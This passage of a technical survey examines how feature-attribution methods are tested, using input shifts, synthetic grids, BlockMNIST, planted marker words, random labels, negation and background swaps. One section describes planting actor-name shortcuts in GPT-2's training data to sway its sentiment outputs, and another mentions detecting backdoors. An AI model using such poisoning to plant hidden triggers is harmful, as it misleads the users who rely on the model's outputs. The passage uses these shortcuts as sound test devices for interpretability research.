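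This is reasonable support for the idea, although the closer match also reduced accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, so the networks differed in other ways. If the idea is right, a logit map may look tidy because it reflects what cats generally look like, and a user could mistake that for the evidence the network used to tell this cat from a dog.

Choosing the log probability or a difference of two logits as the target removes $g$. With two classes, the gradient of the log probability is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference, where $p$ is the probability of the target class, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident. The gradient of the difference lacks this factor, but the user has to choose a rival class, and comparing cat with dog gives different scores from comparing cat with car. Neither target makes gradients unique in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret note that two networks can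 have nearly equal losses and very different loss gradients, because small, rapid oscillations in a function can change its gradient a lot while barely changing its value.

### Shifting the input and correcting the bias

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, change the numbers that represent a picture and adjust the network to compensate. They add a constant vector $m$ to every input and subtract $w\cdot m$ from the bias of each neuron in the first layer, where $w$ is the neuron's weights. The weighted sum is then the same as before:

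$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

All later activations, the output and the input gradient are therefore unchanged. For the user, only the file format of the pictures has changed, so the scores should not change either.

Suppose a network computes $2x$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel of medium brightness has the value 0.5, so the output is 1. If the scale runs from −1 to 0 instead, the same pixel has the value −0.5 and the function becomes $2x+2$, so the output is still 1.

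| Score | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, baseline 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, black baseline | 1 | 1 |

Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second. The sign flips because the scores measure the pixel against a different colour on each scale.

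Kindermans and colleagues made this change to an MNIST digit classifier with 98.3 per cent accuracy and found the same pattern. The input gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps for both versions of the network. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

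Guided backpropagation thus passes a test of invariance after failing the test with random weights. A blank map would pass this one too, just as fresh noise passes the other, so neither kind of test is much use alone. The pass also depends on the two networks having the same weights. Both of these expressions equal $x$:

$$\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$$

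At $x=2$, guided backpropagation gives a score of 1 for the first model and 2 for the second, because it discards the negative term that should reduce the score. Plain gradients don't share this limitation, since a derivative depends only on the function, although Kindermans and colleagues state that they do when the weights differ.

A black baseline is not a complete remedy. Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the smallest pixel value in the data, which keeps up with a shift only if the shift is the same for every pixel. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead, the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. They then chose a shift so as to produce a particular map $\hat s$. Solving $(x+m)\odot\nabla f=\hat s$ for $m$ gives

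$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\nabla f}-x$$

with division part by part. They used a hand-drawn cat for $\hat s$ and limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with both baselines then displayed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

Shifting the baseline along with the input removes the problem for every choice of $m$, including the cat. Integrated gradients then stay the same, because both versions have the same difference between input and baseline and the same slopes along the path between them. Occlusion and Shapley values also stay the same, because they run the model on the same pictures in a different encoding. The user should specify the baseline as a picture before preprocessing and pass it through the same steps as the input. Many pipelines subtract the average pixel value from each image, so a baseline of zero after preprocessing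 represents a mid-toned picture instead of a black one.

This determines how to encode a baseline but not which picture to use as the baseline. Black and grey baselines give different scores on the same network because they represent a missing part of the picture differently, and both sets of scores can be invariant to every shift.

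## Tests on inputs where the right answer is known

The tests so far compare one set of scores with another. A researcher who builds the data or the network can also compare the scores with a correct answer, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their digits and rectangles.

Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known right answer. In ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, people marked the words that justify the correct label of a text. Sarpong and Commey note that attribution methods that do well on other measures often miss these words. The methods may still be right, because a model can reach the correct label from different words. Grammar gives a firmer answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) contributes a dataset in which the subject of a sentence determines the form of the verb. But in "the keys on the old shelves are",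 a language model might predict "are" because of "shelves" rather than the subject, "keys", and a high score for "shelves" would then be correct.

A designed test can rule out more, but how much depends on the design. If part of the input has no connection to the output, its score must be zero. If it is connected but carries no information about the label, a model gains nothing by using it but may still respond to it.

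### Image regions with no connection to the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, placed four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and rewired the classifier so that each photograph had its own final layers and no connection to the others. In this set-up, called DiFull, the class score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. They measured the share of positive attribution that falls in the right cell:

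$$L=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{target cell}}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{grid}}A^+(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive score of pixel $p$. A perfect map gets 1 and an even spread gets 0.25. The bottom-right photograph belonged to the same class as the top-left one, to expose methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

The input gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients were almost perfect. Occlusion also did well, though it loses a little when a patch straddles two cells. These methods were almost certain to pass, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero and covering it changes nothing. The test is more informative about methods without this guarantee. GradCAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it gives a feature map the same weight at every position. If the two photographs produced equally strong features, it would score 0.5. RISE,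 a perturbation method that covers the picture with random masks, gave noisy maps for about half the images. A pixel outside the target cell gets credit whenever it shares a mask with a pixel inside.

Disconnecting a photograph also removes its effect on the classifier completely, which deleting it may not do. As Rao and colleagues point out, a grey patch put in its place can still affect the classifier through the patch's shape and location.

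They also passed the whole grid through the unmodified classifier, and gradient-based scores at the pixels were nearly as likely to be positive outside the target cell as inside it. The right answer is no longer certain in this test, because in a grid with two breeds of dog, the classifier's score for one breed did depend on features of the other dog. The methods localised much better when applied to the last convolutional layer, where integrated gradients and gradient × input came close to GradCAM. GradCAM's earlier advantage therefore came partly from explaining only the last stage of the network.

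The 2023 extension, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, covers seven convolutional networks and adds layer-wise relevance propagation. That method localised best on the ordinary grids, but only with settings that give extra weight to positive contributions. Rao and colleagues show that one can rewrite a network, without changing its output, so that this method gives high scores to pixels with no influence. They call good localisation on the disconnected grids necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows the right scores within the target cell. A map that put all its attribution on one arbitrary corner of the right photograph would also score 1.

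### Input gradients and a region without information

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether large input gradients mark the part of an image that determines its class. Each picture in the paper's BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The gradients highlighted both blocks, even though the networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy and blanking the patch changed almost no predictions.

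Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks every place where a digit could appear. They trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit. They use the term feature leakage for when the gradient for one image marks the location of useful features in other images.

A simplified version of the data shows why. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is the signal, which is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the other nine numbers are zero. A network that computes $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, whichever one holds the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradients are equally large at every position where the signal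 can occur and zero elsewhere. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

The gradient describes this function accurately, because changing any of the five numbers would change the output, but it is a poor guide to where the signal is. Gradient × input and occlusion with a zero baseline would give the whole score to the signal, because the other numbers are zero.

In BlockMNIST the patch is not blank, and the problem was more widespread. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all highlighted both blocks. Since occlusion highlighted the patch, covering parts of it must have changed the class score, even if doing so rarely changed the winning class. The network therefore responded to the patch even though the patch carried no information about the label, and some of the supposed leakage probably describes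 the network correctly.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, removed the effect. The gradients of networks trained this way highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch, and the other attribution methods also stopped leaking. Shah and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the ten numbers suggest one. If an adversary can shift each number by 0.35, it can turn a sum of 1 into $1-5\times0.35=-0.75$ and reverse the class. A safer network ignores small values:

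$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\max(0,\,x_i-0.35)-\max(0,\,-x_i-0.35)\big]$$

For a signal of +1, the same attack leaves an output of at least 0.30, so the class stays correct. The gradient of this function is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. Robust training therefore makes the map cleaner by changing the network, so a clean map from a robust network is weak evidence about a standard network trained on the same pictures.

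The informative pixels in natural images are unknown, so Shah and colleagues kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on them, and repeated this with the smallest. For standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy whenever less than about 40 per cent of the picture was kept. The pixels with the largest gradients gave better accuracy for robust networks, and for standard networks without convolutions on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This comparison is weaker evidence than BlockMNIST because retraining shows what the remaining pixels reveal about the label, which may differ from what the original network used, and because the pattern of blanked pixels can itself outline an object.

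### Planted shortcuts in text

In text, a researcher can plant a word that gives away the label and check whether the scores find it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They invented marker words, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the labels of the copies by one of three rules:

- **Single word:** one marker means class 0 and another means class 1.
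- **Word in context:** these markers determine the class only if a further marker is present.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The altered copies made the datasets 20 per cent larger. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with markers, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for models trained only on the original data. A model could still have used ordinary sentiment words alongside the markers, so they also tested the models on texts in which the rule reversed the original label, and the results were very similar.

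The tests use two measures, precision and mean rank. If a rule has n markers, precision is the share of the n top-ranked words that are markers. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the markers. If a method ranks one marker of an ordered pair first and the other ninth, its precision on that input is 0.5 and its rank is 9.

Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts. A method that earlier work had dismissed as too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT, a pre-trained transformer. Results depended on details such as whether the target was a logit or a probability, how a word's derivatives were combined, and which baseline integrated gradients used. In one review, the word "eastwood" had the highest score under one version of the gradient, the lowest under gradient × input and LIME, and an intermediate score under integrated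 gradients.

The two-marker rules are especially relevant to context because neither marker changes the label on its own. But every text in the marker test set contains a complete shortcut, so a method that always gives unusual words high scores would also do well. A stricter test would remove one marker and check whether the other's score falls. The training data included real texts with a lone marker and an unchanged label, so training encouraged the models to ignore a lone marker.

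These shortcuts are also all or nothing. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted weaker ones by making one actor's name appear only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, with such names in 0.3 per cent of its training reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 per cent when the "bad" actor replaced the original name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 per cent when the "good" actor did. With names in 1 per cent of the training data, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading actor. At lower frequencies, even a name that matched its class only 80 per cent of the time reduced accuracy by 4 points.

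This allows a finer test of attribution. A researcher can vary how strongly the model relies on a name and see whether the name's score rises too, or replace the name with a neutral one in a single review and compare the change in the model's output with the score. Eshuijs and colleagues report that their own method, which traces the decisions of individual attention heads back to words, detects the names effectively. They derived it from how GPT-2 processed these same names, so it may work less well on other shortcuts.

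Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored a language model's internal features instead of words. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, in which only a few features are active at once. They tested attribution on pairs of texts that differed by a known piece of sentiment and measured its AUROC, the probability that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Attribution scored 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

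The failure on deletions may come partly from how the scores are calculated. If the baseline is zero and a feature is inactive, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give it a score of zero, even if its absence decided the output. This can also make scores look more specific to an input than they are. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scores computed for each example seemed to rank features by importance better than scores averaged over many examples, but that this advantage came from which features were active in each example. Individual scores were still better at predicting the direction of an effect.

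### Random labels and favourite positions

Another test uses inputs that contain no signal. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens. Since no position or token predicts the label, they argue that high scores should be spread evenly across both, and that any consistent preference for particular positions or tokens is a bias.

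They made three datasets, each with 8,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test sequences. One mixes the tokens "table", "the" and a full stop, another contains only full stops and commas, and the last puts different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and slightly larger model of the same type, with ten random seeds each. For every test sequence, they recorded the token with the highest score under each of six methods. One of these, Partition SHAP, estimates Shapley-type values by removing tokens in nested groups.

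To measure a preference, Kamp and colleagues pooled the top tokens from all ten seeds and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between their distribution $P$ over positions and the uniform distribution $U$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}},\qquad M=\frac{P+U}{2}$$

It is 0 if every position gets the same share and rises towards 1 as the two distributions separate. A method that always chose the first of 20 tokens would get 0.92. With 10,000 top tokens, chance alone would produce about 0.02. These are the position values for full stops and commas:

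| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If the excess were all at one position, a value of 0.11 would mean that 12 per cent of the top tokens fell there instead of the expected 5 per cent. A value of 0.53 would mean about 60 per cent, and 0.66 about 76 per cent. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient's top tokens were heavily concentrated at the start of the sequence. Those from integrated gradients were spread more evenly, but were more often full stops than commas.

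Of the two rows for integrated gradients, the one marked "multiplied by the input" is probably the standard method, since the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues already multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. The other row is probably only the averaged gradient. If so, the low values of 0.11 and 0.16 belong to the averaged gradient, and the standard method is in the middle of the table.

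On the punctuation data, the plain gradient's preference for particular positions in ModernBERT was only 0.05, but its preference for particular marks was 0.56, the highest of any method. Kamp and colleagues see a trade-off between the two preferences, with BERT on the whole favouring positions and ModernBERT favouring tokens. Part of this trade-off follows from how the data were built, because each mark appears at a random place and a method that always chose the same mark would spread its choices evenly over the positions. Two models are also too few to establish a general trade-off.

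### Whether the preference comes from the method

A model can treat positions differently even when its training data is controlled for words and positions. Such controls therefore do not support Kamp and colleagues' conclusion that the bias should stem from the method and not from the model. Suppose a classifier trained on random labels happens to output 0.8 when the first token is a comma and 0.2 when it is a full stop. It will be right half the time on new sequences, as expected, and every accurate method should give the first token the top score. Chance-level accuracy shows that a model has learned nothing useful, but the model may still rely on some positions more than others.

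The results contain evidence that position preferences depend on the model. These preferences varied between seeds by more than chance in every combination of model, method and dataset. The method is the same for every seed, so the differences must come from the trained models. Pooling the seeds averages out these differences, but all ten models start from the same pre-trained network, so any dependence on position inherited from it would remain.

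Choosing only the top token is also a problem because it discards the size of the score. The classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.33 to 0.55. When two classes are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, a model that gives every sequence the same label scores 0.33. If such a model's output barely changes with the input, all the attribution scores may be close to zero, with the top token's score only negligibly higher than the rest. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures based on deleting tokens, were close to zero for every method, so they could not show that the plain gradient was unusual.

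Differences between methods on the same models are stronger evidence. Whatever ModernBERT's dependence on position was, it was the same for all six methods, so the choice of method must explain why the plain gradient gave 0.66 and LIME gave 0.07.

This still does not prove that the larger value is an error, because the two methods measure different things. The plain gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in a token's embedding, and those changes need not lead from a comma towards a full stop. A model's output could be very sensitive to such changes at the first position but barely change when one punctuation mark replaces the other. The gradient would then give the correct slope but a misleading picture of which token mattered. Swapping commas and full stops at each position and recording the change in output would settle the question for these models.

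Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the other five was the furthest from uniform in all six position comparisons and in four of the six token comparisons. They cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be biased. But if most methods are fairly close to uniform, a method that is far from uniform will also differ from the others.

### Three sentences in six orders

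Their other experiment used a task that the classifiers could learn, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text joined three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. The training data had 900 sets (5,400 texts) and the test data had 100 (600 texts). Both classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.98.

If one of the three sentences contains the strongest causal phrase, that sentence appears in each position twice over the six orders. A top score that follows the phrase will therefore fall in each position equally often. If the top score tends to stay in the last sentence whatever that sentence contains, it depends on position.

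The preferences were much smaller than with random labels. BERT's top tokens fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT, the distances from uniform were between 0.01 and 0.03 on non-causal texts. On causal texts, they reached 0.11 for Partition SHAP but only 0.01 for LIME. With three places, a distance of 0.11 would mean that about 46 per cent of the top tokens fell in one of them instead of 33 per cent. Perturbation methods can therefore differ from one another as well as from gradient methods.

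The even spread is a better standard here, because the models saw every order in training and the correct label didn't depend on any one position. But any one of the three sentences is enough to determine the label, so a model that relied mostly on the last one would lose no accuracy. BERT's scores may therefore reflect how the model actually uses the sentences. That doesn't explain the gap between Partition SHAP and LIME on the same ModernBERT classifiers, though this gap is far smaller than the one between the plain gradient and LIME on random labels.

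## Tests that change the surroundings of a feature

Reordering a text's sentences moves a word but barely changes its meaning. Putting "not" before "good" reverses what "good" contributes, so negation is a more demanding test of whether a score follows the context.

### Negation

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs 2 for "good", −1 for "not", −2 for "not good" and 0 for an empty review, which is the baseline. If $g$ and $n$ are 1 when "good" and "not", respectively, are present and 0 otherwise, the simplest function with these outputs is $f=2g-n-3gn$.

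| Method | "good" alone | "good" in "not good" | "not" in "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, gradient × input | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley value | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Every method's score for "good" falls when "not" is added, as it should. The methods differ on whether the new score is positive or negative, and both answers are defensible. Removing "good" from "not good" raises the output from −2 to −1, so occlusion gives −1. The Shapley value is 0.5, the average of this −1 and the 2 that "good" adds by itself.

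In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) tested gradient and perturbation methods on LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, trained on Yelp and film reviews. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion of single words all scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. In a logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed weight, the weight of "favorite" was in the 93rd percentile. Their own method, contextual decomposition, splits the network's internal state into what comes from a phrase alone and what involves other words. It scored "my favorite" as strongly positive.

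Murdoch and colleagues found the same pattern across the Yelp data. When a short phrase contained a part with the opposite sentiment, the older methods' scores for positive and negative parts had nearly identical distributions. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure, but the example of "not good" suggests otherwise. If "favorite" after "used to be" makes the review worse, a negative score is correct for that sentence. In a related objection, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that a model that ignores word order is an inadequate standard for an LSTM, which can use word order.

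In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, Murdoch and colleagues looked for film reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, such as one that praises an actress and then complains about her choice of roles. Nothing negates the praise, so it should still count in the film's favour, but integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87 per cent of the positive passages. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the scores separated positive from negative passages, compared with 0.61 for gradient × input, 0.58 for occlusion and 0.33 for integrated gradients. People labelled the passages, so some of the errors may be the LSTM's, but all the methods explained the same LSTM.

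Murdoch and colleagues also measured what a negated phrase adds beyond its parts, which is −3 for "not good" in the example. This quantity is the finite difference that corresponds to a mixed derivative. Contextual decomposition clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", but the occlusion scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

A test can also keep "not" fixed and change the word after it. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) did this with layer-wise relevance propagation, using "very negative" as the target class. The score of "not" was positive before words like "good" and "funny" and negative before words like "horrible", as it should be. A squared gradient can't show this change of sign because it is never negative.

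Arras and colleagues later averaged the same method's scores over 213 two-word phrases that a classifier had judged negative, each a negation followed by a positive word. The negation scored 2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word scored −1.4, so the positive word still counted as positive, unlike "good" under occlusion in the example. These results don't carry over to gradient × input, because the two methods aren't equivalent in LSTMs, which multiply activations.

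### A subtraction task

Words in a sentiment task have no agreed correct attribution score, so Arras and colleagues also trained LSTMs on arithmetic. Each input was a sequence with two marked numbers, and the output was the first marked number minus the second. The sign of a number's contribution therefore depends on whether it comes first or second. They trained 50 networks, each with a single hidden unit.

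Gradient × input passed, with scores that had a correlation of 0.98 with the first number and −0.99 with the second, and 98 per cent of its total score fell on the two numbers. Occlusion had correlations of 0.99 and −0.69, and only 25 per cent of its total fell on the two numbers. Both methods were nearly perfect on addition, where order doesn't matter.

Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks behaved erratically when a marked number was missing, because every training input had contained two. Replacing any position with zeros also creates an input that never occurred in training, which may be why irrelevant positions received so much of the score. Occlusion scores can therefore respond to context for the wrong reason, because removing one part of the input changes how the network processes the rest.

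### Negation in newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examined a model that scores how well a text matches a chest X-ray. In a negated prompt about pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the negation had a gradient-based score of 0.107. Further training raised it to 0.112, and training on pairs with opposite meanings raised it to 0.127. An increase is plausible, but the differences are small and come from one prompt.

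*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives an example from the kind of language model used in current chatbots. In a negative film review, its method placed the phrase "very little positive" among the top tenth of scores. This is encouraging, because "positive" alone would mislead a reader. But the display shows only which words scored highly, not whether "positive" counted for or against the film. Scoring the same review without "very little" would have been more informative.

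### Averaging over the neighbours

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, want the score of a word or phrase to stay the same whatever surrounds it, so that the effect of combining it with its neighbours can be scored separately. Ordinary occlusion doesn't allow this because its scores depend on every other word in the sentence. They point out that contextual decomposition scores also depend on the other words, although the method was designed to avoid this.

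Their method, sampling and occlusion, replaces the $N$ words around a phrase $p$ with words drawn from a language model, and measures the effect of masking $p$ each time:

$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in S}\Big[s(x_{-\delta};\hat{x})-s(x_{-\delta}\setminus p;\hat{x})\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's output, $x_{-\delta}$ is the sentence without the $N$ neighbouring words, $\hat{x}$ is one sampled replacement for them, $S$ is the set of samples, and $\setminus p$ means that padding replaces $p$. When $N=0$, this is ordinary occlusion. When $N$ covers the whole sentence, Jin and colleagues call the result context-independent importance.

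Take "The film is not good" and let only the word before "good" vary. Suppose the language model proposes four words:

| Word before "good" | Output | Output with "good" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| quite | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| very | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| really | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ordinary occlusion gives "good" a score of −1 in this sentence and 2.5 in "The film is very good". Sampling and occlusion gives it the average over sampled contexts, 1.5, in both. If the same procedure gives "not" a score of −0.5 and "not good" a score of −2, combining the words contributes $-2-1.5+0.5=-3$ beyond their separate scores. A display that shows both words and phrases can mark "good" as positive and "not good" as negative.

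Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and $N=10$. To test the scores on film reviews, they compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear model, and phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases. The table gives the correlations. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with SHAP, and the last row averages over real training sentences instead of sampled ones.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
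|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Training-sentence average | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The word results are weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The linear model gives each word one coefficient for all sentences, so a method that averages out context has an advantage. On Yelp reviews with an LSTM, the average over training sentences reached 0.91, higher than any other method. The phrase ratings are a better standard, and on them sampling and occlusion did much better than ordinary occlusion with BERT and slightly better with the LSTM. But these ratings, like the coefficients, are for phrases outside their sentences, so neither test shows whether a score is right for a particular sentence.

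Performance improved as $N$ grew and then levelled off, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that words rarely interact with distant ones. Participants who ranked explanations by how much each made them trust the model also placed sampling and occlusion above GradSHAP, though people can trust a wrong explanation.

### One sentence or many

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, remove the input altogether. Their input-agnostic saliency map shows what a classifier associates with a class, rather than scoring the pixels of a given photograph. The method starts from random samples, repeatedly nudges them to make the class more likely, and accumulates the gradients into one image.

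Akhtar and Jalwana argue that maps of single inputs depend too weakly on the model. A panda on a chair and a queen on a throne may have similar outlines and so receive similar maps, although the classifier processes them very differently. Both maps could still be correct, because a map shows where the influential pixels are, and these may form the same outline in both photographs. But the maps don't show which features the classifier found there, and a picture of the class may help with that. Akhtar and Jalwana offer it as a complementary tool and use it to detect backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a tampered classifier choose a particular class.

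The choice between these kinds of score depends on the decision they inform. Somebody contesting the removal of a post needs to know what each word did in that post. A context-independent score of 1.5 for "good" would not explain why the classifier rejected "not good". Jin and colleagues accept that context independence makes their score a global explanation, which describes the model's average behaviour.

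The average is more useful for finding a general fault. Kennedy and colleagues (2020) averaged sampling-and-occlusion scores over many posts and found that hate-speech classifiers gave too much weight to names of groups, such as "muslim" and "jews". A single post could not have established this, since a group's name can matter legitimately next to an insult. They then retrained the classifiers with a penalty on those scores:

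$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap G}\phi(w)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual loss, $G$ the list of group names and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty.

To check for false alarms, they used New York Times articles that mention the groups and are presumably not hateful. After they retrained the model on posts from the social network Gab, it classified 83 per cent of the articles correctly, up from 78. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report* and found a similar rise, from 70 to 75 per cent. With posts from the forum Stormfront, however, the original experiment found a rise from 92 to 95 per cent, while the repeat found a fall from 92 to 91. So although the scores revealed a real fault, lowering them did not reliably fix it.

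An average can also hide a strong dependence on context. A word that adds 2 to the classifier's score in half of its sentences and subtracts 2 in the other half averages zero, the same as a word that has no effect. Reporting the spread of the sampled differences with their mean would distinguish the two. The average depends on which sentences the language model generates, so a classifier for medical notes and one for film reviews need different samples.

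### Changed image backgrounds

In images, the equivalent of changing the neighbouring words is to keep the object and replace the background. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this with 3,602 pictures from ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They showed each object on its original background, on black, and on backgrounds from its own class, a random class and the next class in the list.

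They applied GradCAM, two variants of it (GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM), guided backpropagation and FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers. The target was always the class the model ranked first. They excluded LIME and SHAP because these don't give smooth maps, so the study leaves the main perturbation methods untested. For each map $A$ they calculated the share of the total score on the background:

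$$V_C=\frac{\sum A\odot(1-M)}{\sum A}$$

where $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

When the classifier was right, this share hardly changed from one background to another. That stability may be correct, because a classifier that identifies the object on an unrelated background may be relying on the object each time. The result therefore doesn't establish Adhikari and colleagues' conclusion that the methods are poor at identifying irrelevant backgrounds. Their classifiers remained mostly accurate on the altered pictures. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 96 per cent on the originals to between 82 and 90 per cent on the altered ones.

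When the classifier was wrong, the background's share of the attribution was about 20 per cent higher. This is consistent with a new background misleading the model and the scores reflecting its influence. The misclassified pictures may also differ in other ways, so comparing the same object before and after the background changed would be stronger evidence.

Backgrounds also received a larger share of the attribution score in the model that depended on them more. A ResNet50 trained only on ImageNet-9 lost an average of 15 points of accuracy when backgrounds changed, while one trained on the full ImageNet lost 10. ScoreCAM gave backgrounds more than 60 per cent of the total score for the first network and less than 40 per cent for the second.

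Black backgrounds still received more than 30 per cent of the attribution score, and backgrounds of noise or plain average colour gave similar results. Adhikari and colleagues call this misattribution because such backgrounds contain no information. But a model can respond to an uninformative background, and ResNet50's accuracy fell from 96 to 88 per cent on black ones. The GradCAM family also enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the picture, which spreads an object's score past its edges. And since backgrounds filled more than 30 per cent of every picture, a completely even map would have given them more than 30 per cent of the score. Measuring how much the class score changes when grey replaces black would show how much of the background's share is a mistake.

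### Influence through generated text

A language model that writes several sentences creates part of its own context. Suppose the prompt describes a shop that has 3 boxes of 4 apples and sells 2 apples. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Scoring the prompt directly against the last line leaves the first line in place. Removing the sentence about the boxes may then barely change the probability of 10, because 12 is still in the context, even though the model used that sentence to calculate 12.

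Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up the indirect influence as well. Their method, called CAGE, applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated sentence and scores both the prompt and the earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated sentence receives a total influence of 1. If $A$ is the table of these direct influences, the total influence is

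$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ through two, and so on. For the apples, the numbers might be:

| Influence on | Boxes | Sale | First line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Last line, direct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Last line, total | 0.64 | 0.36 | – |

The total score for the boxes is $0.1+0.6\times0.9=0.64$. The sale's direct score is three times that of the boxes, but the boxes score higher than the sale once the path through the first line is included.

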